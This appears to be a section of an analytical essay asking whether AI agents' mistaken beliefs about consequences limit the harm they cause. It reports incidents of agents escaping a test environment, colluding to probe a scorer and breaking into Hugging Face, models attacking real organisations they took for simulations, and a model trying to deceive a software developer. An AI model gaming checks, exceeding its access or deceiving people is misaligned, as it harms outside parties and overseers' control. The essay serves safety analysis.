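If they are both right, confusion rules out the catastrophes that only a superintelligence could cause, but not harm from weaker systems. Confusion also comes in degrees, as the researcher pointed out, so a system that badly misjudges people might still be able to shut down a hospital's computers.

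### Which harms require a good plan?

Harms differ in how much a system has to know about the effects of its actions to cause them:

| Harm | What the system has to get right | Effect of lacking interventional grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice that a person carries out | Instructions that may already exist in text | Blocks only advice that depends on untested effects |
| Accidents | Nothing | Makes them more likely |
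| Short attacks by trial and error | How to try something and read the result | Slows the attack |
| Long plans to gain power | How people will react to steps that it can take only once | Would probably make the plan fail |

A person who follows dangerous advice can supply the knowledge the model lacks. If the instructions don't work, the person can change something and try again, so the model may only need to get most of the steps right. Bad advice can also hurt people whom nobody meant to harm. In the drug example, a model that confused survival among treated patients with the effect of treatment would recommend the drug for everyone, and more patients would die than if nobody took it.

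An AI system can cause harm by accident, without planning to. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, perform example tasks on random web pages. The model came across a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip through its form. The police had flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator spent time on it. But a more believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, even if the model hadn't foreseen that.

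In a trial-and-error attack, a system can make up for poor predictions with more attempts. If one computer in a group of 1,000 has a certain weakness and an agent doesn't know which one, it will have to check about 500 on average to find it. Software can do this much faster than a person can. The method works less well if failed attempts alert someone or lock the attacker out.

Long plans to gain power depend most on knowledge that trial and error can't easily supply, such as how people will react when they discover the plan. A system that misjudges their reaction will probably fail, but it may also try when a better-informed system would wait. If it were as overconfident about seizing power as the stock trader's imitator was about its profits, it might try even though it was bound to fail, and it could hurt people before they stopped it.

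Failed attempts at least warn people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of a major attack by AI agents in July 2026 called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. If poor planners reveal themselves early, their ignorance gives people time to respond, but this helps only if people notice and act.

### The attack on Hugging Face

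That attack is an example of what can happen when agents are wrong about consequences. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

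Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

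Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours they worked out how to produce the secret answers without completing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

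The agents had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a text that didn't describe the conditions they were working in. Knowing more about what happens after they submit an answer would have removed their main reason for attacking another company, though it wouldn't have made them honest.

The agents' plan also failed. By July 13, they hadn't found a general way to get past the scorer, and the break-in had given them little useful information about it. But they had already gained access to some of Hugging Face's live systems, credentials and internal data. Judging the agents' danger only by whether they reached their goal would have missed this harm.

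The agents partly overcame their ignorance by experimenting together. Submitting work ended an agent's run, so that agent couldn't use the result. Some agents agreed to submit anyway so that the others could learn what the scorer did. This let the group test the scorer repeatedly, even though each agent could submit only once.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Ignorance of the harm therefore doesn't explain their participation. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the model that did most of the attacking, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Their account of the agents' reasons comes largely from what the agents wrote, which may not be the whole explanation.

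### Did Anthropic's models think their targets were real?

Anthropic's models provide a more direct test, because several of them wrote that they were in a simulation while attacking real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret data. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

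In July, Anthropic said that the models had mostly acted on a false belief about what was part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The three models had in fact reached different conclusions:

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
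|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation, despite much evidence to the contrary | Continued until its session ended |
| An internal research model | Part of a simulation, and later real | Stopped |

The internal model comes closest to a case of harm through ignorance. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a copy. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record, it usually carried on attacking, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

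Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to proceed. Here too, a correct belief about permission would have made the model safer.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. Early on, it wrote that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The software later ran on 15 real systems.

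To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer responses one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and hadn't seen the instructions that described everything as a simulation.

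Those instructions were a good reason for doubt at first. Suppose they made a simulation 99% likely, and each new response was twice as likely to come from a real system. If the responses were independent, seven of them would be enough to make a real system the better bet:

Odds of a real system = (0.01 / 0.99) × 2^7 ≈ 1.29

A realistic simulation would produce many convincing responses together, so the responses aren't fully independent of each other. A careful reasoner would therefore need more than seven. But Mythos 5 saw many more than that, and it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

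A false belief doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour either. Anthropic edited the record at a point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model said it was real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

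Timing also mattered. When Anthropic reminded the model to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects the model kept going largely because it had already started. It also warns that its edits and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original tests, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

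In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it wrongly assumed that an unrelated software project belonged to its target, and tried to deceive the developer who maintained it. The plan rested on a mistake and failed, but the developer still had to deal with it, refusing the model's code twice.

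Anthropic later replayed this incident with changes. When the model's notes included a warning beforehand that it might harm real people, the chance that it would start the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. Information about the consequences helped far more before the attack started than after.

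All of these agents had tools and further training, so none was a pure predictor. The incidents therefore can't show how much safer a lack of interventional grounding makes a base model. But they are evidence against the assumption that mistaken beliefs about consequences keep people safe. In several cases, an agent attacked someone outside its test partly because of such a mistake.

### How many steps can current agents manage?

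An agent can do serious damage through a long plan only if it can stay on task for many steps. The runs that led to Anthropic's first three incidents and a fourth it found later involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in one of them.

METR measures this ability with a *time horizon*, an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* indicates that the model had reached the limits of the test. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, which could ruin a plan in which every step has to work the first time.

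AISI tests models on simulated computer networks where an attack takes many steps. Blockport's *Claude Mythos Completes Simulated Attack, Solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which usually takes human professionals about 20 hours. One complete attack doesn't show that the model can do this reliably. A simulated company is also an easier target than a real one if nobody is watching its network and changing the defences.

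These abilities are improving quickly. In May, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

These tests all involve computers, where an agent can often correct a wrong guess within seconds. The results are strong evidence that poor initial knowledge doesn't prevent long attacks on software. They are much weaker evidence about plans that depend on how people will react over months, because the tests never require an agent to predict such reactions.

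### How long the protection could last

Tools already remove most of the protection that a poor grasp of consequences gives against attacks on software, and an attacker could write prompts that help an agent choose better experiments. A little more training may also turn a predictor into a planner, as it did with the video model that learned to move a robot arm.

Knowledge of how people react is harder to gain, but possible. If a company ran 10,000 copies of an assistant and each sent 20 messages a day, it would collect 200,000 examples a day of what people did after receiving a message the assistant chose. The company would have an ordinary commercial reason to train the next version on these records. If it did, and the records included all of the assistant's inputs, that version would gain interventional grounding in how to get people to reply, agree or pay.

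Those records would still contain no example of a government discovering that an AI system was trying to take control. A system would remain uncertain about the steps of a long plan that have no precedent. But it could learn about more and more of the other steps, and its developers might not know which gaps in its knowledge had been making its plans fail.

Some protections don't depend on gaps in a model's knowledge of consequences. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in its tests would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the incident with the malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training, including more alignment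 training, may explain the improvement, though it hasn't established the cause. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target.
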